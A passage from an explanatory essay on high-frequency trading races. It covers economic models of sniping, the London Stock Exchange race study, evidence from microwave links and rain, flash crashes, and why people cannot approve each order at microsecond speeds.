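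The equation also predicts this. If the value in the example jumped four times a minute instead of twice, the spread would rise to about 1.7 cents and the prize to about 8.6 cents a minute. Firms spend more on speed in markets where values jump more often, whatever the equipment costs.

The data cover one pair of products over seven years and come from the researchers who built the model to explain them. They are good evidence that competition did not eliminate this opportunity, but they can't show that the firms spent the whole prize on speed. In the model, that result follows from the assumption that any firm can enter and buy equally good equipment. If one firm had a lasting lead, investors would not necessarily pay less. A slower market maker would lose every race and just break even at a spread of 1 cent, taking in 5 cents and paying out 5. The leader could therefore charge slightly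 less than 1 cent and keep most of the money as profit.

### Why one firm cannot stop alone

Suppose the five firms agreed to give up their fast equipment. They would all receive the news later but still at the same time, so each would win as many races as before. The spread would stay at 1 cent and each firm would be 1 cent a minute better off. Budish and colleagues call the firms' position a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would gain from an agreement that each has a reason to break.

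The profits of a single firm, in cents per minute, show why. The table keeps the spread at 1 cent and the number of firms at five:

| | The other four keep their equipment | The other four give it up |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its equipment | 0 | +4 |
| This firm gives it up | 0 | +1 |

If the other firms give up their equipment, a firm that keeps its own wins every race. It takes the whole prize of 5 cents, pays 1 cent for speed and is left with 4 cents, four times what it would get by keeping to the agreement. Each firm knows that the other four have the same temptation.

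If the others keep their equipment, a firm that stops saves 1 cent and loses 1 cent of income, so it has no reason to stop. The zeros in the table come from free entry, which has already removed all profit. Any barrier to entry makes stopping costly. With only four firms in the race, each would earn 1.25 cents and spend 1 cent, so a firm that stopped would give up 0.25 cents of profit. It would lose more if it had already paid for a cable or custom chips that it could not resell.

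Like the snipers, a market maker needs fast equipment, even if it has no wish to snipe anybody. It uses the speed to cancel outdated quotes before snipers can trade against them, and without it would lose all of these races instead of four in five. For the same reason, a firm cannot on its own add a pause for a person to look at each order.

An agreement among the firms would help only the firms. Investors would still pay 5 cents a minute, because snipers would still hit stale quotes, only slightly later. The spread would fall only if someone changed the rule that rewards the first message.

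In the model, society loses the whole 5 cents because the equipment only decides who wins. This counts every payment for speed as resources used up, but part of the money is a transfer to exchanges. Budish, Lee and Shim (2019) argue in *Will the Market Fix the Market?* that exchanges make substantial profits by selling co-location and fast data feeds. Investors bear the cost either way, but fees that become exchange profits don't use up resources. Those profits do give exchanges a reason to keep the race going.

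### Models in which speed is useful to others

Speed is pure waste in this model partly because Budish and colleagues assume that investors always find a quote waiting and trade immediately. Faster equipment therefore cannot help anyone find a trade. Other economists drop that assumption.

In *Equilibrium Fast Trading*, Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2015) model a market split across many exchanges, where an institution may fail to find a good quote before it disappears. A fast connection helps it search, which makes some additional trades possible, and both sides gain from them. But it also lets the institution see market information before slower traders do and profit at their expense. When the institution decides whether to buy the connection, it counts both kinds of profit and ignores the harm to others. Institutions therefore buy too much speed, though some of it is worth having.

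Suppose, with invented numbers, that a connection costs 3 dollars a day and brings an institution 2 dollars from better trades and 2 dollars at the expense of slower traders. The institution buys it and makes 1 dollar, but the market as a whole has spent 3 dollars to gain 2. A second institution takes the same amount from slower traders but gains 4 dollars from better trades, which alone justifies the cost. A ban would stop both purchases, while a tax of 2 dollars, equal to the harm done to others, would stop only the first. Biais and colleagues also find in their model that a tax on investment in speed works best, and that even a choice between a market with fast traders and one without them is better than a complete ban.

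*Trading Speed Competition* adds another possible benefit of spending on speed. It treats speed as the ability to monitor the market, both for firms that post offers and for those that accept them. When one side monitors more closely, the other is more likely to complete a trade, so each side's spending helps the other. Whether this outweighs the waste depends on how much more a trade is worth if it happens sooner. An investor who might otherwise miss a trade altogether could gain a good deal, but it is harder to see what an investor gains when a trade happens three microseconds earlier.

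Menkveld and Zoican model what happens when the exchange itself becomes faster. In their model, high-frequency market makers face fast speculators, whom they call "bandits", and slower investors who trade for their own reasons. Fast firms can act only at fixed intervals, and a faster exchange shortens those intervals.

Between the news and the next moment when fast firms can act, an ordinary investor may arrive and take the stale quote. On average this doesn't hurt the market maker, because the investor is as likely to lose from the news as to gain from it. If 10 investors arrive per minute, the chance that one arrives within a second is about one in six, and within a millisecond about one in 6,000. On a faster exchange, therefore, more stale quotes are still there when the bandits arrive, and the market maker has to charge a wider spread. The first version of *Need for Speed?* (Menkveld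 and Zoican, 2014) concluded that a faster exchange makes trading more expensive. Above a certain speed, market makers also start paying to monitor the news, which protects them but doesn't benefit investors.

The published version, Menkveld and Zoican (2017), is less one-sided because it takes into account that market makers dislike risk. A market maker that has to wait to change its quotes may trade with an investor just after news has moved the price, and it wants compensation for that uncertainty. A faster exchange reduces the uncertainty and so narrows the spread. Whether investors gain overall depends on how often news arrives compared with investors, and on how much market makers dislike risk. Budish and colleagues exclude this benefit by assuming that firms care only about average profit.

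Menkveld and Zoican tested the first version of their theory on an upgrade at Nasdaq's exchanges in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, which cut the exchanges' delay from 2.5 milliseconds to 0.25 in February 2010. High-frequency market makers' losses to better-timed orders rose from 0.39 to 2.50 basis points, and the spread these firms charged rose by 32 per cent. Both increases fit the theory, but the exchanges introduced co-location at the same time, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a faster exchange from that of faster firms. The size of the effect is also surprising. If investors arrived evenly, a change of two milliseconds would hardly alter who reaches a quote first. Menkveld and Zoican can reproduce the rise only because real trades come in short bursts. They also cite a study of a similar upgrade at the German stock exchange, which found that spreads narrowed for the smallest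 shares and did not detectably change for most others.

More fast firms don't necessarily widen spreads. *High-Frequency Trading Competition* (Brogaard and Garriott, 2019) tracks 11 high-frequency firms that began trading on Alpha, a new Canadian exchange, over four years. As they arrived, trading became cheaper for everyone else, and spreads on Alpha approached those on the Toronto Stock Exchange. Budish and colleagues' equation doesn't predict this, because its spread doesn't depend on the number of firms. Budish and colleagues assume that market makers already compete as hard as they can. Market makers on a new exchange probably didn't, so each new firm could add competition as well as the ability to snipe.

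The absence of private information also matters, though more for the proposed remedy, batch auctions, than for the race. *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022) adds investors who know something the market makers do not. Batch auctions made trading cheaper for investors when no one had such information, as Budish and colleagues had found, but not always when some investors did, because market makers could then charge more than their costs in the auctions. Sniping still occurs in the model when orders arrive one at a time, so firms would still have a reason to pay for speed.

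## How much does the race cost, and is it wasteful?

The trade between S&P 500 futures and SPY gives a first idea of what the race is worth. In an early version of their paper, Budish and colleagues counted about a thousand of these opportunities a day, worth about 75 million dollars a year in total, or roughly 300 dollars each.

Other pairs of prices that usually move together also fail to do so over very short intervals. The researchers found almost no correlation between the share prices of Home Depot and Lowe's, two American home-improvement chains, or between those of the banks Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. They thought all trades like the one in SPY might together be worth billions of dollars a year, but hesitated to give a precise figure.

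The profit from each opportunity held steady in SPY as the race got faster, but not in every market. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) studies a form of arbitrage on cryptocurrency exchanges in which a trader carries out several operations in quick succession. On Binance, the usual time between the first two operations fell from 70 or 80 milliseconds to less than 10, and the profit from each sequence also fell.

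Getting from one trade to a total is hard because a researcher has to know which prices firms trade against each other and which gaps they could have exploited. Some gaps close before a signal can travel between the two exchanges, and others appear only because of errors in the exchanges' clocks. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) uses public quotes and counts a chance to snipe whenever the middle of the spread jumps more than a cent beyond the previous best quote. This count doesn't show whether anyone raced for those chances.

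### Finding the losers of a race

An exchange's public data show every offer that enters the book, leaves it or trades. A sniper who arrives too late changes nothing in the book, so the data don't record the attempt. If one firm buys 200 shares and four others try to buy the same shares a few microseconds later, the data show only one ordinary purchase.

But the exchange does reply to the four losers. Snipers mostly use immediate-or-cancel orders. If such an order cannot trade at once, the exchange cancels it and notifies the sender. A market maker that tries to cancel a quote after someone has traded against it gets a message that it is too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used these failure messages to find races. Budish also helped develop the theory that the study tests.

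The UK's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain the messages from the London Stock Exchange. They cover the FTSE 350, the 350 largest British companies, for nine weeks from August to October 2015. After dropping one day with corrupted data, the researchers had 43 trading days and about 2.2 billion messages. A single clock stamped every message at the outer edge of the exchange's network, beyond which a firm's own equipment makes no difference.

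To count as a race, a group of messages had to meet four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book.
- At least one of them tried to trade, and the others tried either to trade or to cancel.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- They all acted at "the same time".

No two messages arrive at exactly the same moment, so for the last condition the researchers counted messages as simultaneous if the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest firms needed another 29 to respond. A message that arrives 100 microseconds after another therefore cannot be a reply to it, and both senders were probably reacting to the same outside news. The resulting time limit averaged about 200 microseconds,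 and the researchers capped it at 500.

Very few of these groups arose by chance. For an average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, messages that could have been part of a race arrived slightly more than once a second. If they had arrived at random, two would have fallen within 200 microseconds of each other on the same side of the book about 1.4 times a day, but the researchers found 537 races a day.

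### Half a tick at a time

That is about one race a minute for each FTSE 100 share. The 250 smaller companies averaged 70 races a day each, and a quarter of them had hardly any. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, although the median margin was 46 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races, the message that arrived second won because the exchange's gateways take slightly varying times to process a message.

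Races in an average FTSE 100 share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day, but they accounted for about 22 per cent of its trading by value.

A single race is worth very little. To estimate the profit, Aquilina and colleagues compared the price in the race with the middle of the spread ten seconds later. The average profit was about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step in price), or roughly £2 per race. The median race in FTSE 100 shares made nothing, and more than a quarter of all races lost money by this measure. The firms in London were evidently racing on signals that were right only on average, whereas in the theory the public signal reveals exactly what the share is worth.

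Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. They also lost more than 80 per cent, since they were mostly racing each other. They did about 80 per cent of the buying and selling against waiting offers in races but had posted only 42 per cent of those offers. Four of the six were mainly snipers and took five times as much in races as they provided.

In London, attempts to trade won about 90 per cent of races, although the market makers in the theory race to cancel their quotes. The top six firms tried to cancel in about 35 per cent of the races over their own quotes, and slower firms in fewer than 8 per cent. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that a slower firm usually learns that someone has traded against its quote before it has worked out that the quote is stale. When the top six failed to cancel, they lost 1.7 basis points on the value traded, almost as much as the 1.9 that slower firms lost.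 Outside races, both groups made a small profit from posting quotes.

### From London shares to five billion dollars

Race profits on the London Stock Exchange came to about £132,000 a day, or 0.42 basis points of the value of all trading in the FTSE 350. Under the theory, investors trading outside races bear the cost, which is 0.53 basis points of the value of their trading. On that basis, someone who buys £10,000 of shares pays about 50p, which hardly matters to a household, and a fund that trades £1 billion pays about £53,000.

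Aquilina and colleagues also estimated how much cheaper trading would be if nobody could snipe. Their rough arithmetic for an average FTSE 100 share shows where the answer comes from. A market maker earns about 3 basis points on each trade, the distance between the price and the middle of the spread. When a sniper hits a stale quote, the price then moves by about 5 basis points, so the market maker loses 2. Races are about 23 per cent of trading in such a share, and the market maker has to recover its losses from the other 77 per cent:

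(5 − 3) × 23 ÷ 77 ≈ 0.6 basis points

The saving is about 20 per cent of the 3 basis points that investors pay. It is smaller for less traded companies, and 17 per cent for the whole sample. These figures are projections, because sniping never stopped during the nine weeks, and they depend on market makers competing hard enough to pass on the whole saving.

The results also depend heavily on what counts as the same time. The researchers repeated the analysis with fixed time limits:

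| Time limit for a race | Races per FTSE 100 share per day | Share of all trading by value | Race profits as a share of all trading | Possible fall in trading costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 0.20 basis points | 7% |
| 100 microseconds | 389 | 13% | 0.26 basis points | 9% |
| Main method, about 200 on average | 537 | 21% | 0.42 basis points | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 0.60 basis points | 28% |
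| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 0.74 basis points | 42% |

(Only the count of races is limited to the FTSE 100.)

The figures for a limit of 3 milliseconds are probably too high, because some of the "losers" may have been reacting to the winner's trade. But every version misses races in which the slower firms saw that they were too late and sent nothing. Requiring at least three participants instead of two reduces the possible saving from 17 to 10 per cent. The evidence that races are common is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any one estimate of their cost.

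The researchers estimated worldwide race profits by applying London's rate of 0.42 basis points to the value of share trading on nearly all the world's exchanges, because race profits in London rose and fell closely with the amount of trading. In 2018 this trading was worth about 114 trillion dollars, which gives race profits of 4.8 billion dollars for the year. The lowest and highest rates in the table give 2.3 and 8.4 billion. For 2020, when the pandemic increased trading, the same calculation at London's rate gives 6.5 billion.

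The five-billion-dollar estimate assumes that every exchange resembles London's in 2015. More than half of the total, about 2.8 billion dollars, comes from three US exchange groups, but the sample contains no US trading. American shares trade on many more exchanges than British ones, which creates more opportunities to snipe, so the US rate could well be higher. Some exchanges' figures include opening and closing auctions, which the researchers would have preferred to exclude. The calculation omits private trading venues and all trading in futures, bonds, currencies and options. Five billion dollars is a reasonable order-of-magnitude guess for shares, and the total for all markets is probably larger.

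Researchers still rely on these results. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) uses both the 5 billion dollar and the 17 per cent figures, although the data behind them are now eleven years old. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) finds trades in Chicago futures only a few microseconds apart and gives races as the leading explanation. CME's public data cannot confirm this because they contain no failed attempts. The trades might also be so close together because firms react to one another's trades, or because the exchange's systems release orders in groups.

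### What automation did for spreads

Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic trading made markets cheaper for investors overall. They note that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds.

Algorithmic trading spread while much else in the market was changing, so it is hard to show that computers caused the fall. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2007), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, used a change at the New York Stock Exchange to separate the effect of algorithmic trading from those other changes. Until early 2003, specialists at the exchange published the best buying and selling prices by hand. The exchange then introduced software that published a new quote whenever the order book changed, which gave trading algorithms much quicker information. It switched shares over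 in stages, so the researchers could compare shares that already had the software with shares that did not yet have it.

The researchers could not see which orders came from computers, so they estimated algorithmic trading from the number of electronic messages relative to the value of trading. After the switch, algorithmic trading increased and spreads on large companies' shares narrowed. The main reason was that market makers lost less to better-informed or faster traders, probably because algorithms could update their offers before they became stale. The researchers found no significant effect for smaller companies, but their method was also weaker for those companies. The published version, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), also reports narrower spreads, particularly for large companies' shares.

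This is good evidence for automation, but it concerns a much slower market than the one in London in 2015. Even at the end of 2005, a large New York share received about 250 electronic messages a minute, or one every quarter of a second. The software also replaced a person who had to publish each quote by hand, whereas a firm that beats another by 5 microseconds does not replace anyone.

Market makers also kept part of the gain. In the 2007 draft, Hendershott and colleagues found that these firms earned more per trade after the switch. They suggest that the best algorithms had little competition at first because new ones took time and money to build. If the same thing happened when sniping stopped, investors would save less than the 17 per cent that the London study projects.

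Other evidence suggests that removing delays of several seconds is valuable. Taiwan's stock exchange collected orders and matched them in batches until 2020, when it began to trade continuously. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reports that trading in small and medium-sized companies became cheaper and their prices more accurate, while the effect on the accuracy of large companies' prices was marginal. Faster traders got more of the benefit, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more than before.

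### When market makers buy the speed

Some evidence in favour of speed comes from the period when firms were already racing. *Trading Fast and Slow* (Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues) studied an optional co-location upgrade at Nasdaq's exchange in Stockholm. Most of the firms that paid for it were market makers. They used the extra speed to avoid being sniped, and they could keep offering the best price even when they held a large position. Trading became cheaper for firms that had upgraded and for those that had not.

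Part of the spread covers the market maker's losses when prices move against it after a trade, and the market maker keeps the rest. *Paying for Speed*, an article from a co-author's university, Smith School of Business, reports that in Stockholm the spread narrowed and the part that market makers kept fell, while the effect of trades on prices stayed the same. So investors seem to have gained mainly because market makers accepted a smaller margin, not because sniping decreased across the market.

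The result is almost the opposite of what Menkveld and Zoican found at Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges, where spreads widened after the exchange became faster. In Stockholm, the upgrade's buyers were mainly firms that wanted to protect their quotes, whereas a faster matching engine helps both snipers and market makers. Neither study isolates the effect of the upgrade it examines, because the Stockholm firms chose whether to upgrade and the faster engine arrived together with co-location.

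### What happened when it rained

Rain is a better test because traders cannot choose when it falls. When heavy rain or snow interrupts the microwave links between Chicago and New Jersey, the firms that use them switch automatically to fibre and lose their advantage. Shkilko and Sokolov (2016), in *Every cloud has a silver lining*, compared trading in wet and dry periods in 2011 and 2012, when only a few firms had access to microwave links.

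They used readings taken every 15 minutes at 83 weather stations along the route. Rain or snow was heavy enough to count as a likely disruption in about a tenth of these intervals, and disruptions lasted 49 minutes on average. They then examined the 100 most heavily traded funds on the New York markets, most of which follow an index as SPY does, and adjusted for market volatility at the time.

Heavy rain slowed the fastest firms by a few milliseconds. In the 15 seconds after a trade, the price then moved about 7 per cent less against whoever had posted the offer. Spreads narrowed, which made trading cheaper for investors, and prices became less volatile. The number of trades also fell, probably because the fastest firms had fewer stale quotes to hit.

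Bad weather might also affect traders' moods, so the researchers repeated the test using only rain in Ohio, which all the microwave routes cross but where few financial firms have offices. The results held. Futures trading in Chicago did not change when it rained, as one would expect if the firms used their links almost entirely to carry news from Chicago to New Jersey.

In the winter of 2012–13, one microwave operator began selling the latest prices to anyone who would pay a modest subscription, and its competitors soon followed. After that, rain no longer had any measurable effect on trading costs. Spreads were also narrower in the three months after the change than in the three months before, and trading volume rose. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the rain result, because other things may have changed over the same months.

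Bill Harts, who headed the Modern Markets Initiative, a lobby group for high-frequency trading firms, replied that the study showed the market working well. He said some measures worsened while only a few firms had microwave links, then recovered once access was widely available. He is right about the result. Investors paid more because some firms were faster than others, and that speed gap closed without any firm having to slow down.

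But the speed gap closed only on this route and with this technology. A firm that finds a faster radio or a better chip opens a new gap. In Budish and colleagues' theory, sniping continues even when everyone is equally fast. The London data contain hundreds of races a day between firms only microseconds apart. Shkilko and Sokolov measured the cost of one speed advantage, which is only part of the cost of the race.

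Shkilko and Sokolov's result does not fully fit the simplest version of the theory either, in which the spread stays the same whether or not the market maker is as fast as the snipers. In New York, the spread narrowed when the fastest firms lost their lead, and they suggest that competition among market makers increased.

### The value of the last microsecond

*Rationalizing Latency Competition in High-Frequency Trading*, an essay on the blog of the trading firm Headlands Technologies, defends the race even down to nanoseconds. Headlands has an obvious interest in the question, but the essay's main argument is serious. A market maker that buys futures in Chicago may want to sell the matching shares in New York immediately to protect itself from price changes. The price can move against the market maker before that order arrives, so it charges a wider spread to cover the risk.

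The essay compares this risk to the price of an option, which grows with the square root of time. If the delay halves, this part of the spread falls by about 30 per cent:

1 − √½ ≈ 0.29

So investors did benefit when the journey was cut from 8 milliseconds to 4. But by the same formula, they gain almost nothing from the tiny leads that firms compete for today, though such a lead can be worth a great deal to the firm that has it. On a journey of 4 milliseconds, the 3.2 nanoseconds in dispute at Eurex would reduce this part of the spread by about 0.00004 per cent, yet Mosaic says that the same 3.2 nanoseconds quadrupled its share of races won.

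In an essay, Headlands Technologies responds that market activity comes in bursts, so a lot can happen in a few tens of microseconds. That may justify a cut from 100 microseconds to 10, but it is a much weaker reason for a cut of 3 nanoseconds. The firm concedes that exchanges now take tens of microseconds to process an order and that it is difficult to see how saving nanoseconds helps. It argues that technology developed for the race will later have other uses, such as letting exchanges list more products on less hardware. That could happen, but the firm doesn't estimate how much those uses would be worth.

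The essay also argues that quick trading prevents feedback loops. If gold rises in London, traders in America raise their prices, and traders in London may then mistake the American rise for fresh news. According to the essay, billions of people each make about one financial transaction an hour, which together is more than one every microsecond, and prices should adjust to each transaction before the next arrives. But the essay also acknowledges that most of these transactions are too small to move a price. A firm also cannot stop a feedback loop between London and New York faster than a signal can cross the Atlantic, which takes tens of milliseconds by cable.

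The studies the essay cites, like those of New York and Stockholm, compare markets with more and less automated or high-frequency trading. None compares a market in which firms react in 10 microseconds with one in which they react in 9. The evidence that automation helped investors is strong, and there is some evidence that faster market makers helped too. The best direct evidence on the last few microseconds is the London study, which suggests that competing over them hurts investors.

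### How much of the prize is wasted

Firms compete for the 5 billion dollars. That figure would equal the waste only if they spent the same amount on speed and the spending had no other use. Nobody outside the firms knows how much they spend. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) notes that investment in co-location and private networks is confidential in traditional markets, and studies blockchains partly because the results of speed races are easier to observe there.

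The fibre line and microwave networks between Chicago and New Jersey cost about 100 million dollars a year over five years, while trading SPY against the futures was worth about 75 million a year. The links also carried news for many other trades, so firms did not spend more than they could hope to win. The comparison is rough, but the two sums are of similar size, which fits the theory that firms keep spending until their costs equal what they can win.

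Cables and towers may not be the largest expense, since Aquilina and colleagues consider skilled people perhaps the most important thing firms buy for the race. But according to the Headlands essay, the whole industry employs only a few thousand people and takes in less than $30 billion in most years, so it can hardly be draining talent from the rest of the economy. The waste is therefore small compared with the economy, though that doesn't mean being a nanosecond faster is useful.

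Any part of the prize that the racing firms keep as profit is not waste, and neither are the fees that become exchange profits. The firms probably keep some of the prize, because six of them win 82 per cent of races, so entry is evidently harder than the theory assumes. If the central estimate is right, the loss for shares is therefore probably less than 5 billion dollars a year.

There may also be effects that none of these sums include. Gbenga Ibikunle, a professor of finance at the University of Edinburgh, reports in International Banker's *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (2026) that high-frequency trading influences what companies pay to raise money and how much they invest, and that the effect varies from company to company. Companies invest far more than trading firms spend on speed, so even a small effect of this kind, good or bad, could be larger than the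 cost of the race.

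## Why can no person approve each order at these speeds?

A race decided by microseconds leaves no time for a person to approve each order, but people often make the broader claim that no person could approve orders in a modern market at all. Finextra's *Robot traders set to oust humans from the trading floor* quotes a working paper for the UK government's Foresight project, which describes humans as "too bandwidth-limited, and too slow" to compete with coming computer technology. Limited bandwidth and slowness are different problems, because a firm can hire more people to read more orders, if it can afford them, but hiring doesn't make anyone faster.

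### A quarter of a second to press a button

In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (2015), Woods, Wyma and colleagues measured how quickly 1,469 New Zealand adults pressed a mouse button when a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The task involved no decision, because the right response was always to press. People took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after the researchers subtracted the delays of the screen and the mouse. They needed about 131 milliseconds to notice the target and the rest to move a finger. Earlier large studies that used computers found higher averages, from 233 to almost 400 milliseconds, partly because their equipment added delays.

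A quarter of a second is therefore a fair round figure for human reaction time. It is 25,000 to 50,000 times as long as the usual lead of 5 to 10 microseconds in the London races, and more than 5,000 times as long as the median lead. Choosing quicker people would hardly help, because the youngest group in the study was only about 20 milliseconds faster than the oldest, and even that difference is at least 2,000 times the usual lead.

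Approving an order also takes longer than pressing a button, since the reviewer has to read which share is being traded, the price and the size, and decide whether they make sense. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) cites a figure of about 650 milliseconds for a chess grandmaster just to realise that her king is in checkmate. A glance at even a simple order probably takes more than three seconds.

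A person who approves a chip's trading rule in advance has not approved each order, because they have not seen the orders the rule will later produce. To approve an order at a particular price, they would have to look again each time the price moved.

### Three thousand reviewers

The number of people a firm would need follows from how many orders it sends and how long each review takes:

reviewers needed at once = orders per second × seconds per review

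If a firm sends 1,000 orders a second and each takes three seconds to review, it would need 3,000 people reviewing at once, plus more to cover breaks. With only 1,000 reviewers, it would clear about 333 orders a second, and the queue would grow by about 667 a second. After one minute, about 40,000 orders would be waiting, and the last of them would wait another two minutes.

The Chicago Fed describes trading programs that can send thousands of order messages per second, so 1,000 per second is a realistic rate for a busy moment, though probably not for a whole day in one market. In the London data, Aquilina and colleagues counted about 150,000 messages per share per day, including the exchange's replies. Every order or cancellation gets at least one reply, so participants sent at most 75,000 of these messages. For 350 companies and a trading day of eight and a half hours, that is an average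 of no more than about 850 orders and cancellations per second from all firms together. Reviewing them would take about 2,500 people even if they arrived at a steady rate, and they actually arrive unevenly.

Reviewers could save time by approving orders in batches, but they would not be reading each order. A person who looks at a list of 1,000 orders for three seconds spends an average of three milliseconds on each. The reviewer might still notice that the total is too large, which is useful.

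Sniping needs far fewer reviewers than this. The FTSE 350 had about 71,000 races a day, so a firm that sent one order in every race would need only about seven reviewers if the races came at even intervals. The firm could easily hire seven people, but each race would be over before they could approve the order.

### What a glance costs

At 30 dollars an hour, a reviewer would cost 2.5 cents for a three-second glance at an order. The average race in London was worth about £2, or roughly 3 dollars at the time, so a sniper could afford to have someone glance at every order.

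A market maker's ordinary quotes are worth much less, and many never trade because the firm cancels and replaces them as the price moves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a market maker keeps 20 cents from each completed trade and sends 50 orders for every one that trades. At 2.5 cents for each three-second review, it would spend 1.25 dollars on reviews to earn 20 cents. It could cover the cost only if at least one order in eight traded. If a proper check took 30 seconds, it would cost 25 cents, and the firm would lose money even if every order traded.

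The 3,000 reviewers would cost one firm 90,000 dollars an hour. In a little over two hours, the firm would spend as much as all the racing firms together made in a day from races in FTSE 350 shares.

The firm might also get little benefit from this spending. In the reaction test, people only had to watch for targets for about four minutes, yet they failed to respond in time to about 3 per cent of them. Checking orders is a different task, but a reviewer would have to judge 1,200 an hour, nearly all of them harmless, and would probably miss some of the bad ones.

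Approving each order would be much more practical for an investor. If a pension fund buys 10 million dollars of shares in 2,000 orders of 5,000 dollars each, one person could review every order in 100 minutes. This would cost 50 dollars, or 0.05 basis points, about a tenth of what races cost investors in London. The three-second delay would matter little. A share that typically moves 1 per cent in a day moves about 1 basis point in three seconds, and for a fund that isn't reacting to news, the move is about as likely to help as to hurt. The fund's algorithm would also cancel and replace some orders, but even 20,000 reviews would cost only 500 dollars and take three people a day.

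| Activity | Reaction time | Volume | Cost of a three-second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sniping a stale quote | Too slow by a factor of thousands | About seven reviewers for all FTSE 350 races | 2.5 cents, against about 3 dollars per race |
| Cancelling a stale quote | Too slow by a factor of thousands | Similar to sniping | Usually small compared with the loss avoided |
| Routine quoting | Too slow whenever the price is moving quickly | Up to thousands of reviewers | Often more than the order earns |
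| A large investment | No obstacle | One to three people for a day | 50 to 500 dollars on 10 million |

A firm that wanted human approval could let a program cancel quotes and have people approve only new ones, since a cancellation puts no new order into the market. This would protect the firm from some sniping, but after each cancellation it would be out of the market until someone approved a replacement quote.

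### Price moves that end before anyone can react

Johnson and colleagues looked for signs of human slowness in US share prices from 2006 to 2011. They searched for moves of more than 0.8 per cent that took less than 1.5 seconds and consisted of at least ten steps in the same direction. They found 18,520, about a dozen per trading day. Two of their examples, a crash and an upward spike, each took 25 milliseconds. According to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, such moves were still occurring about a dozen times a day several years later.

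The sizes of price moves lasting more than a second followed a power law, meaning that larger moves became rarer at a regular rate. Price changes over hours and days follow similar patterns. When the researchers included shorter moves, the pattern broke down at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes. They concluded that the market changes from a mixture of people and machines to an "all-machine phase" at roughly these durations.

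Johnson and colleagues explain the price jumps with a model in which traders watch the last m price moves and choose among 2^(m+1) strategies. A program that has to act within milliseconds must be simple, so m is small. If m is 3, there are only 16 strategies, so 100 programs would average about six to a strategy. Many then buy or sell at the same moment, and the price jumps. If m is 9, there are 1,024 strategies, so traders seldom crowd into the same one. In *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), a University of Miami press release about the published version of their paper, Johnson calls such a crowd a "cyber mob".

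The change in the crashes' character at the grandmaster's 650 milliseconds is striking, but the data contain only prices. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they might need to know who traded to rule out other explanations.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blame market rules for these crashes. They examined 5,140 of them from four turbulent months and traced 68 per cent to intermarket sweep orders. A sweep order trades immediately on one exchange, without a search for better prices elsewhere. The sender must take the best offers on other exchanges at the same time, but US rules protect only the best price on each exchange. The rest of the order can therefore trade at very poor prices on one exchange while better ones remain on others. On 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 per cent in less than 400 milliseconds and then recovered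 immediately. Sweep orders accounted for the last 57 of the 58 trades in the fall.

The label on a sweep order doesn't show whether a person or a program decided to send it. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, asked whether a person could have sent one. They reasoned that a person can send one large order, but only a program can send many small orders within milliseconds. In nearly 60 per cent of 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008, a single order appeared to move the best price by at least 0.5 per cent. Their data recorded times only to the nearest second, so it is harder to distinguish one large order from a burst of small ones.

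*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), a later study from the same research group, used much finer data, recorded in milliseconds for 2014 and in nanoseconds for 2021. It again found that one large jump in the best price often accounted for most of the move. Spreads usually widened beforehand. The researchers think that traders cancel their offers and leave gaps in the book, and that an order then moves the price across a gap. Most events came just after the main trading session opened or closed, when there are few offers in the book. If this explanation is right, the events don't require fast programs reacting to one another, but the researchers could not confirm it because they did not have the complete order book.

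The dispute matters for human approval because a person cannot step in during a fall that lasts 400 milliseconds, but might have been able to review the order that caused it. If many programs together cause the fall, each order may look harmless, so a reviewer would have no reason to stop it. If one large order causes it, a person could have spent three seconds reviewing that order first, unless the sender was in a race. These events are therefore good evidence that people cannot intervene once a fall has started, but much weaker evidence that they could not have approved the orders beforehand.

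Laboratory evidence supports a milder version of Johnson's claim. In *Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets*, Cartlidge and Cliff had people trade alongside programs in a simple electronic market. They report that when the programs acted faster than people can, people and programs traded with each other less than they would in a fully mixed market. The effect grew gradually as the programs became faster, but people were not shut out of the market.

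### The market maker that loses every race

A market maker can stay in business without winning races. In an appendix to the London study, Aquilina and colleagues show that a slow market maker can still break even when snipers hit its quote every time it becomes stale.

In the earlier example, with a spread of 1 cent and five fast firms, a slow market maker loses 5 cents a minute to snipers instead of 4, but saves the 1 cent a minute that a fast one spends on equipment. All five fast firms can then be snipers, and each still breaks even.

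The result depends on how rivals respond. In Budish and colleagues' original model, slow firms had no role because a fast firm could offer a slightly better price, win investors' trades and still snipe the slow firm's quote. The appendix assumes that the slow firm would cancel its quote in response, so the fast firm could not count on profiting from both the trades and the sniping, and would have no reason to undercut.

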